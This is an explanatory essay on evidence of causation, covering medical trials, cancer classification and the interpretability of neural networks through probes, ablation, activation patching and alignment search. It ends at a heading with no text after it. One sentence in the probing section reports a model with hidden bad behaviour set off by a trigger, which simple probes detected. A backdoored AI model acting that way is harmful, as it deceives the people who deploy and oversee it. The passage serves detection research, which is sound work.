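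The preference for trials can, however, harm patients. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply enough oxygen. A treatment called ECMO passes their blood through a machine that adds oxygen. Williamson reports that survival rose from about 20% to about 80% in observational studies, and doctors understood in detail how the machine worked. Researchers still ran randomised trials. In the first, the only baby assigned to standard treatment died. At least five more trials followed, with further deaths in the control groups.

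Williamson argues that these trials were unnecessary. ECMO had better support than the heart drugs, because doctors had seen more babies survive with it, while the case for the drugs relied on their effect on extra heartbeats. But comparisons with earlier patients can exaggerate a benefit if care has improved in other ways. A trial could therefore give a better estimate of how many lives ECMO saved, even if the evidence already showed that it saved some. Ranking the evidence can't settle whether that estimate justified withholding ECMO from some babies, which is an ethical question.

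### What EBM+ would change

The EBM+ group, which includes Russo and Williamson, wants to keep evidence-based medicine's explicit rules but apply them to mechanisms as well. Reviewers would separately assess how well the evidence supports a correlation and how well it supports a mechanism, instead of placing all evidence in one ranking. They would then use both assessments to judge the causal claim.

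Clarke and colleagues propose grading evidence of a mechanism more highly when independent methods and research groups confirm a feature of the mechanism, when researchers have found most of its features, and when similar mechanisms exist elsewhere. The grade also goes up if the mechanism is robust, meaning that it works under a wide range of conditions. Dragulinescu (2016), in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making*, argues that to judge robustness we must ask whether the mechanism still makes a difference when conditions vary. If so, grading evidence of a mechanism also requires experiments.

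The proposal resembles an approach from 1965, when the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that a correlation is causal. Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, sort most of them into their two kinds of evidence. The strength and consistency of a correlation, for example, are evidence of difference-making, while biological plausibility and analogy are evidence of a mechanism. Experiments can be evidence of both. But Hill said that none of the nine was indispensable, which fits a flexible use of both kinds of evidence better than a rule that requires both.

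Hill helped to design an early randomised trial that shows what mechanisms can add to an experiment. In 1947, Britain's Medical Research Council began testing streptomycin, a new antibiotic, on patients with tuberculosis. After six months, 28 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had improved considerably, compared with 4 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Four patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 on bed rest.

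The researchers were cautious about this result because they knew how bacteria evolve. Streptomycin took months to work, which gave resistant bacteria time to multiply. By the end of the second month, 63% of the treated patients who were tested had resistant bacteria. After five years, 58% of the streptomycin group had died, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

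Knowing about resistance also suggested adding a second drug, PAS, to kill the bacteria that survived streptomycin. In the next trial, some patients still had detectable bacteria after six months. Among these patients, the bacteria remained fully sensitive to streptomycin in 89% of those on both drugs, compared with 21% of those on streptomycin alone.

Clarke and colleagues present this as a case in which the trial would have misled doctors who ignored the mechanism. It would have misled them about the long term but not the first six months. A longer trial could also have revealed the relapses, but it would not have explained them or pointed to the second drug.

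### How a cancer agency uses mechanisms

Researchers can't ethically give people a suspected poison to see whether they get cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, therefore has to combine observations of people with experiments on animals and studies of mechanisms. Its classifications concern whether something can cause cancer, not how large the risk is.

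Weak evidence of a mechanism can count against a causal claim. In a 2013 report on mobile phones, IARC considered a large study that found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers. A Swedish study also found this correlation. But Williamson explains that the evidence of a mechanism was weak, and the agency did not consider the causal claim established, because chance or bias could account for the results.

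Strong evidence of a mechanism can make up for limited evidence from human studies. Aristolochic acid occurs in some plants used in Chinese herbal medicine. In 2002 IARC judged the evidence from human studies of the acid to be "limited" and did not classify it as an established cause of cancer. When IARC reviewed the acid again some years later, the human evidence was still limited, but much more was known about the mechanism, and IARC classified the acid as a cause of cancer.

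The rules IARC adopted in 2019 explicitly allow for this. Its experts assess evidence on cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanisms. For mechanisms, they look for ten "key characteristics" of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system. Sufficient evidence from human studies puts a substance in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans". A substance can also enter Group 1 if there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it shows key characteristics in exposed people.

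In November 2023, an IARC working group used this second route for PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. Studies of people provided only limited evidence that PFOA causes cancers of the kidney and testicle. But animal studies provided sufficient evidence that it causes cancer, and there was strong evidence that it suppressed the immune system in exposed people and altered the chemical marks that help control their genes, so the working group placed PFOA in Group 1.

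Mechanisms seem to have made up for a missing correlation here. A defender of the Russo-Williamson thesis would say instead that the animal studies and the mechanism together established the correlation in humans. Either description fits the decision, but both assume that what happens in animals also happens in people.

The assumption that results in animals carry over to humans sometimes fails. D-limonene, a substance in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not extend the result to humans. For benzo[a]pyrene, which occurs in soot and tobacco smoke, the agency had no suitable human studies. But the mechanism in animals was well understood, and there was excellent evidence of a similar one in humans, so IARC classified benzo[a]pyrene as a human carcinogen.

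Such judgements can change. DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, causes liver tumours in rats and mice. IARC lowered its classification in 2000 because the process behind the tumours seemed irrelevant to humans. That finding had not ruled out other pathways, and in 2011 the agency raised the classification again after evidence emerged of others, including some that matter in humans.

### Does social science work this way?

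Ghiara considers two objections to applying the thesis to social science. One is that social scientists don't in fact require both kinds of evidence, and the other is that requiring both doesn't work. She replies that many social science methods already combine evidence of difference-making with evidence of a mechanism, and that researchers can use the two together successfully.

One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups live in mixed neighbourhoods, and everyone is content to live among members of the other group as long as they are not in the minority. Anyone who is in the minority moves. Each move changes the balance in both the old neighbourhood and the new one, which can put other people in the minority and cause them to move too. The neighbourhoods end up segregated even though nobody wanted that.

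The model describes a mechanism that *could* produce segregation, but it doesn't show that this mechanism did so in any particular city, where laws, incomes or discrimination by landlords may have contributed more. Broadbent makes the same distinction in epidemiology. Showing how A actually causes B proves that A causes B, but showing how A could cause B does not. To find out whether Schelling's mechanism contributes to segregation in a city, researchers would have to learn whether people there move for this reason, and whether segregation would be lower if they didn't.

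Schelling's model illustrates why both kinds of evidence are useful, but it doesn't show that every causal claim in social science needs both. If a government chose by lottery which families received a cash payment, a large difference in school attendance between recipients and other families would be good evidence that the payments affected attendance, even if nobody knew how the families spent the money.

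### Taking a result somewhere else

A trial shows what happened to the people who took part in it. Anyone who wants to use the result elsewhere needs a reason to think the treatment will work similarly there. Likewise, anyone who applies an explanation of a neural network to new kinds of input needs a reason to think the explanation will still hold.

Clarke and colleagues discuss a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children better. It was highly successful, but a very similar programme in Bangladesh largely failed. Their explanation, from the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, is that the children's paternal grandmothers, not their mothers, usually bought and prepared the food in the Bangladeshi families.

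Knowing the mechanism can change the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teaching the person who chooses a child's food lowers the risk of malnutrition from 40% to 20%, and that teaching anyone else has no effect. If mothers choose the food in 90% of families in Tamil Nadu but only 10% in Bangladesh, teaching mothers lowers malnutrition by 0.9 × 20 = 18 percentage points in Tamil Nadu and by 2 points in Bangladesh. If grandmothers choose the food in 80% of Bangladeshi families, teaching them instead would lower malnutrition there by 16 points.

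The general formula is

P\*(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X), Z = z) × P\*(Z = z).

Here X is the programme, Y is malnutrition and Z is who chooses the food. P is the place where researchers ran the trial, and P\* is the new place. The formula takes the trial result for each type of family, weights it by how common that type is in the new place, and adds up the weighted results.

It works only if teaching the person who chooses the food has the same effect in both places. This is a form of modularity, since the rule linking the programme to malnutrition must stay the same while the mix of families changes. The trial must also include enough families of each type, and researchers must record who chooses the food, which they are unlikely to do unless they already have some idea of how the programme works.

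Howick and colleagues doubt that mechanisms can solve this problem. They argue that knowledge of a mechanism is often incomplete and that what holds in a laboratory may not hold outside it. They also think the reasoning is circular, because to know that the mechanism is the same in the new place, we would need to know so much about that place that the original trial would be unnecessary.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the circle by comparing only the steps at which the two places are most likely to differ. For example, researchers who want to carry a result from rats to humans can check whether the same enzymes break down a chemical in both species, without finding out whether the chemical causes cancer in people. In Bangladesh, a survey of who buys and prepares the food would have revealed the problem without a new trial. Dragulinescu, who once shared some of Howick's doubts, now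 thinks population studies and mechanisms together make it safer to carry results over.

But checking the steps where we expect a difference will not reveal one that nobody expects. Grandmothers might already know what the programme teaches, or might be unable to afford better food. Clarke and colleagues suggest a trial in Bangladesh that teaches grandmothers and records whether they feed the children differently and whether the children's nutrition improves. If nutrition did not improve, the feeding records would help show whether the teaching had failed to change the meals or the new meals had failed to help the children.

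## Why does a neural network need explaining when all its rules are known?

A survey could have shown the planners in Bangladesh who chose the children's food, but researchers can learn all the rules an artificial neural network follows by reading them. The network takes in a list of numbers that represents an image or text and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation on that input, and the activations of the last layer give the answer, such as a label for the image. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them bit by bit until the network does well on a large set of examples.

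A neural network's known rules already form a complete structural causal model. The units are the variables, each unit has one rule, and the input represents the outside influences. In a network that runs straight from input to output, the rules form no loops, so every intervention has exactly one result. To carry out do(activation = 0), a researcher overwrites one number and lets the later layers run as usual. Modularity, which can fail in medicine, holds here by construction, because overwriting an activation doesn't change the weights. The arithmetic also involves no chance, so a researcher can run the same input again with one activation changed and learn what would have happened in that case, which no doctor can do with a patient.

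Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only computing resources limit such experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that physicists start with observations and look for mathematics that describes them, whereas people who study networks start with the mathematics and do experiments to understand it.

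Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) accept in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers have no causes left to discover in a neural network at the level of single weights and units. But a list of weights lets researchers answer questions only one at a time, and only after someone has thought to ask them. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. CLIP's weights determined this from the start, but ordinary reliability tests did not reveal it. Researchers later found units in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

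### A chip that runs three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete access to a system leads to understanding. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor that engineers already understand. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each.

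Biologists often disable a part to find out what it does. Jonas and Kording did this to every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. They reported these counts, which add up to one more than the number of transistors:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
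| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example) and then fetches the next. Its transistors make up adders, number stores and other general-purpose parts that any program can use. Disabling one of the 186 did stop one game and not the others, but presumably because only that game needed the transistor while starting up. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that such findings would carry over to other games.

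Recording from the chip did not help much either. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recent pixel, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those are real features of the chip, but finding them doesn't show that it is following instructions.

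Jonas and Kording sometimes blame interventions for problems that came partly from a poor choice of experiments. They watched the games start but could not play them, and they did not control which instructions the chip was carrying out. They acknowledge that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known it contained any. Someone who suspects that a group of transistors adds two digits can feed it every combination of 0 and 1 and check the sums. So they lacked a hypothesis about what groups of transistors do together, which textbooks supply for this chip but not for a trained network.

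### Fewer rules, same answers

People who try to explain a network are therefore looking for an algorithm, a much shorter set of rules they can follow. Matching the network's outputs isn't enough. The popular method LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one in question. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2023 that LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside. A better test is whether the algorithm still predicts the network's outputs when someone changes the network's internal states.

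Causal abstraction makes this precise. It is the relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one when matching interventions on both give matching results. Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, a map τ (tau) translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω (omega) translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The condition is

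τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

for every intervention i that ω can translate. Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and Run gives the values that all the variables take when we work through the rules. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must end with the same values.

This general condition places few limits on the translation. In the stricter version, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm gets its own group of network units. An alignment map matches activations of that group to values of the variable. For instance, activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) might both stand for "different". A constructive abstraction can simplify a network only by ignoring some units, combining several units into one variable, or treating several activations as one value.

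### Are two pairs alike?

Psychologists sometimes show an animal or a child two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs match. Two pairs match if the objects within each pair are identical, or if the objects within each pair differ. Two diamonds therefore match two smiling faces, and a diamond with a square matches a smile with a frown, but two diamonds do not match a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

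There is an obvious algorithm for this. If the four objects are A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄, each 0 or 1, it has three rules:

- B₁ := 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ := 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
- C := 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

C = 1 means that the pairs are alike.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small network for the task, with weights that they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of four units each, and one output. ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The units in the first hidden layer are

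- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The other two units do the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer then compares the pairs:

- k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- k₃ = h₁ + h₂ and k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

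An output of 0 means that the pairs are alike, and anything above 0 means that they are not. These four inputs cover the possible cases:

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | Alike |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | Alike |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | Not alike |
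| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | Not alike |

If the last rule used +0.99 instead of −0.99, two differing pairs would give an output of 1.98, which is the wrong answer. If it used −1, a single differing pair would give exactly 0, which is also wrong.

To show that the algorithm is an abstraction of this network, we match B₁ with h₁ and h₂, match B₂ with h₃ and h₄, and ignore the second hidden layer. Two equal activations stand for "same", and unequal ones for "different".

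We can now test this alignment with an interchange intervention, which sets a variable in both the network and the algorithm to the value it takes on another input. In the network, this is often called activation patching. We run the base input, (0, 0, 1, 1), with new values taken from the source input, (1, 0, 1, 0). On the source input, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Copying these values into the base run changes the first hidden layer from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0). The second hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the verdict is now "not alike".

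In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ are both 1 on the base input. On the source input, B₁ is 0 because the first pair differs. Copying that value into the base run makes B₁ and B₂ unequal, so C changes from 1 to 0, which matches the network's output. This match is informative because the verdict was "alike" on both original inputs, so copying an answer from one run to the other could not have produced "not alike". We would expect this change if h₁ and h₂ carry the result of the first comparison and the rest of the network uses it.

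An interchange intervention only uses activations that some input can produce. For example, no input of zeros and ones makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. If we forced both to 1, they would be equal and so should stand for "same", but on the base input the output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "not alike". The alignment map therefore has to leave that state without a meaning, and the explanation covers only states that the network can reach by itself.

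### Scoring an explanation

One match is weak evidence, so researchers try many combinations of base and source inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and source are always the same input, nothing changes inside the network, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output without an intervention.

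The small network has 16 possible inputs and so 256 combinations of a base and a source. For either comparison, the network and the algorithm agree on all 256, which gives a score of 100%. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues checked a larger hand-built network that compares three kinds of shape. It has 81 possible inputs, and it matched the algorithm on all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each comparison.

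The score is useful because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose someone proposes that the network compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results are equal. This rival and the original algorithm both amount to checking whether the number of ones is even, so both give the right verdict on all 16 inputs and no test of ordinary behaviour could tell them apart.

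To test the rival algorithm, we treat h₁ and h₂ as its first comparison, between the first and third objects, and copy their values from a run on (1, 0, 0, 1) into a run on (0, 0, 1, 1). Those two objects differ in both inputs, so under the rival algorithm nothing should change. But the output rises to 0.01 and the verdict changes. The rival algorithm agrees with the network on 128 of all 256 combinations, which is no better than chance.

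A low score counts against an algorithm paired with a particular alignment, and another alignment might do better. This matters for trained networks, which are seldom as tidy as hand-built ones. In a network that had learned a version of this task, researchers found no groups of units that matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a hidden layer. Search methods can now look for such rotations. The allowed alignments still need some limit, because Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without one, any algorithm fits any network that meets some minimal conditions.

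Large networks rarely match a short algorithm perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on them as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. How close the match must be depends on what the explanation is for. An average match of 99% could still include a failure on the few inputs that matter most, so for some safety purposes the largest mismatch may be a better measure than the average.

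The algorithm with the highest score is not always the best explanation. Suppose a network handles almost every pair correctly but treats one pair of different objects as the same. We could raise the algorithm's score by adding an exception for that pair. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair and may be a better guide to untested inputs.

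This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that explanations compress what we know by using its regularities. They note that a compressed computer file is also short, but reading it doesn't help anyone understand the original. An algorithm with a thousand exceptions would have the opposite fault, because each exception might be clear but the whole would be hardly shorter than a list of results.

### Does a network contain mechanisms?

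Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain neural networks through their inner workings. Kästner and Crook defend it by arguing that once a network is complex enough, researchers should study it as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform them and testing the result by intervening.

Their main example is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that produces a particular behaviour, and this one involves about 50,000 weights across five layers. The researchers first generated images that activated individual units as strongly as possible, which suggested what each unit detects. They then traced the connections back to the input and found that units sensitive to simple edges feed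 into units that detect lines, which feed into units that detect curves.

To check that the units weren't just responding to particular curved objects, the researchers also tried artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the units still responded. Finally, one of the researchers followed the description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and that network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test. It shows that the description is complete enough to build a network from. But different inner workings could produce similar responses, so the claim about InceptionV1 itself also depends on the connections that the researchers traced.

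This explanation has the form that Machamer, Darden and Craver described for biology: parts, their activities and their organisation. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza applies their account to networks in detail but concedes that it may be unclear how a unit counts as an entity. Rabiza responds by treating units as mathematical abstractions of pieces of hardware. That is awkward if mechanisms must consist of things that push and bind, since the same network can run on different machines. It is less of a problem on Woodward's account, where the test is whether researchers can change the parts separately and whether doing so changes the result. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject the more basic assumption that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation.

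A more practical worry is that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions, because a single unit often contributes to several unrelated tasks. Kästner and Crook reply that a part needn't be a single unit, and that networks can divide more or less cleanly, to a degree that only research can determine. Even if the parts exist, people might lack the concepts to describe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they learn to handle new cases. The curve detectors support the conjecture for one early stage of one network, which is far smaller than a language model with hundreds of billions of weights.

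Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, is more pessimistic. In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, he doubts that researchers can find a network's mechanisms by mapping circuits with the tools of neuroscience, though he doesn't deny that the mechanisms exist. One of his reasons is that, in the worst case, fully understanding a circuit requires a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of units. There are 16 ways to choose which of four units to silence, but with 300 units there are more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gershman adds that seeking only an approximate understanding does not remove the problem.

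These results rule out a method guaranteed to work quickly on every network. They don't show that the networks people train are among the worst cases, but nobody has shown that large trained networks are easy cases either. A good hypothesis can greatly reduce the number of experiments, as it would have for the adders in the microprocessor. Gershman's other reason is that an intervention can appear to locate a function in a part of the network that doesn't normally perform it, and a faster search would not prevent this.

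## How do interventions test an explanation of a network?

To find out whether a network distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers can start by observing it without changing it. They run many sentences through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the distinction, but later layers may never use that information.

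Researchers need a comparison even to show that the information is in the network, because a flexible probe may learn to compute the answer itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success is weak evidence about what the network contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones using a network with random weights.

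### Information that makes no difference

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probes with interventions on a network that counts black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches and updates a vector of activations for each patch through twelve layers. Another vector, the CLS token, gathers information about the whole image and supplies the answer.

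In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape. But when Huang and Chang copied the activations of such a patch from an image with two shapes into the same place in a run on an image with one shape, the network still answered "one". In the middle layers, probes did much worse on these patches, but copying their activations changed the answer from one to two. A probe could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

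Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token already contains the necessary information by the last layers, so the patches no longer matter. They call this interpretation preliminary, but the mismatch appeared in all 20 pairs of images they tried.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way in which a probe can go wrong. Their probes predict a number by giving a weight to each direction in the space of activations. If the directions are chosen so that the activations along them are uncorrelated, the best weight for each is

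weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 with the target and a variance of 2, while another has a covariance of only 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. With no penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the direction that hardly varies dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.48 and 0.01.

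Emneby and colleagues tested such probes on a small network trained on sequences from a simple random process. They used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so no probe could fail because of unseen sequences. The probe without a penalty predicted the process's hidden state with about 1/42 the error of a probe with a well-chosen penalty. But it was a worse guide to what the network used, because changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the network's output, whereas changing them along the other probe's directions moved the output mostly as it should.

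They found the same contrast in the language model Llama-2-7B, with probes for people's years of birth. That result is less clear-cut, because the probe without a penalty also did badly on new names. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related finding: removing features that both a probe and the model's decision relied on flipped many more answers than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

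Testing by intervention matters little if the goal is only to detect a problem, because a signal can predict something without causing it, as a barometer does with a storm. Barez and colleagues describe a model with hidden bad behaviour that appeared only after a trigger. Simple probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

### Removing a component

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. A researcher chooses a task, a component and a replacement value, runs the network with the component overwritten, and measures how much performance falls. If the score drops from 3.5 to 0.7, an 80% loss, that supports the claim that the network depends on the component for this task.

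The replacement value matters. Zero seems natural, but later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual level, so setting it to zero can disturb much more than the information in question. Many researchers therefore use the component's average activation, or its activation on another input. They can also remove a single direction w from an activation vector h and leave the rest in place:

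h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

This is the basis of amnesic probing, in which a probe supplies the direction and the ablation tests whether the network depends on it.

Researchers test whether a circuit is *sufficient* by keeping it and ablating everything else. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. A drop in performance after ablating a component is easier to interpret than no drop, because the network may keep working if another component does the same job.

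### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network produced on a different input. It can show which information a component carries, whereas ablation shows only that the component matters. Consider this sentence, which a language model has to complete:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The answer should be "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 0 means the two names are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7.

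For the corrupted prompt, we change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the answer should be "John". The experiment then has three runs, here with invented numbers:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations. The logit difference is 3.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. The logit difference is now 1.5.

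The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Here the component carries enough information to close three quarters of the gap while the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt. Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the clean behaviour depends on the component.

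The corrupted prompt determines which components patching can identify. These two prompts differ only in which name appears twice. A component that responds only to "gave a drink to" has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it can have almost no effect, even if the network needs it to predict a name at all.

A more precise version, path patching, changes only what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. Testing every connection this way is slow, so researchers have automated the search. A method called ACDC works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose patching changes the result by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects together:

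effect ≈ slope × (clean activation − corrupted activation),

where the slope says how fast the score changes as the activation changes. This takes two runs of the network and one backward calculation, instead of one run for each connection. But it assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two activations, so the largest estimates still need a real intervention to confirm them.

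### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a complete hypothesis about what each component does. If the hypothesis is right, some differences between inputs should not matter to a given component. The researcher therefore replaces each component's activation with its activation on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measures how much of the network's original performance remains.

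For example, in the small network that compares two pairs of objects, the first two units, h₁ and h₂, are both 0 if the first two objects are the same, and otherwise one of them is 1. Suppose the hypothesis is that the rest of the network uses these units only to determine whether the first two objects are the same. Then an input that begins (1, 0) and one that begins (0, 1) are equivalent for these units, since the first two objects differ in both. Swapping the units' activations between the two inputs changes which unit is 1, but the network adds the two units together at the next step, so the output stays the same. It stays the same in all 128 swaps that the hypothesis allows.

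A wrong hypothesis might be that h₁ and h₂ encode only the value of the first object. Under this hypothesis, inputs beginning (0, 0) and (0, 1) are equivalent, but swapping their activations changes the verdict. The hypothesis allows 128 swaps, and 64 of them change the verdict.

An interchange intervention usually tests whether a change predicted by the algorithm occurs, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether nothing changes when the hypothesis implies that nothing should. Causal scrubbing is therefore a demanding test of hypotheses that leave something out, but a weak test of those that leave out very little. For example, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component would allow swaps only between identical inputs, so it would pass without explaining anything.

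### Learning where a variable is stored

The methods described so far require someone to choose which component to change, which is difficult when a network stores a variable across many units that each do other things too. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, automatically looks for the directions in the network's activations that represent the variable. It needs a proposed algorithm, one of the algorithm's variables, a layer of the network, and many pairs of base and source inputs.

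Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the general procedure. We translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between two runs, and translate the result back. In DAS the translation is a rotation R. With h_b and h_s for the activations on the base and the source, the new activation is

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − P)R h_b + P R h_s].

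Here P selects the coordinates to swap, I − P selects the others, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The network then finishes its run from h_new. A good rotation makes the result match what the algorithm would give after the same swap, so DAS minimises the loss

L(R) = average over all pairs (b, s) of ℓ(N_R(b, s), A(b, s)).

N_R(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching interchange, and ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are. For numerical outputs, ℓ can be the squared difference. For a choice among answers, it is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the algorithm's answer a low probability. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts R to reduce the loss, while the network's weights stay fixed.

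If we swap only one coordinate, the formula becomes simpler. Let v be a direction of length 1. Then

h_new = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the base h_b = (1, 2) has the value 2.2 along v, and the source h_s = (4, 3) has the value 4.8. The difference is 2.6, so adding 2.6v to the base gives (2.56, 4.08), which has the source's value along v and keeps the base's value in the perpendicular direction.

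Emneby and colleagues used this version for birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took a person born in, say, the 1920s as the base and one born in the 1980s as the source, and trained v to move the predicted decade to the source's. Without any intervention, the average squared error was 13.7. The direction DAS found reduced it to 6.4, so one direction accounts for much of the information but perhaps not all. Some of the remaining error may come from people whose birth years the model gets wrong even without the intervention.

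Because DAS looks for directions that make the experiment succeed, success on the training pairs is weak evidence, and researchers need to test the rotation on new pairs. Agreement with another method also helps. In Llama, the DAS direction was about 26° from the direction found by the probe with a penalty, but about 85° from the one found by the probe without a penalty. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to 90° apart. The agreement is not fully independent, since Emneby and colleagues used interventions to choose the size of the penalty.

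### How GPT-2 picks the right name

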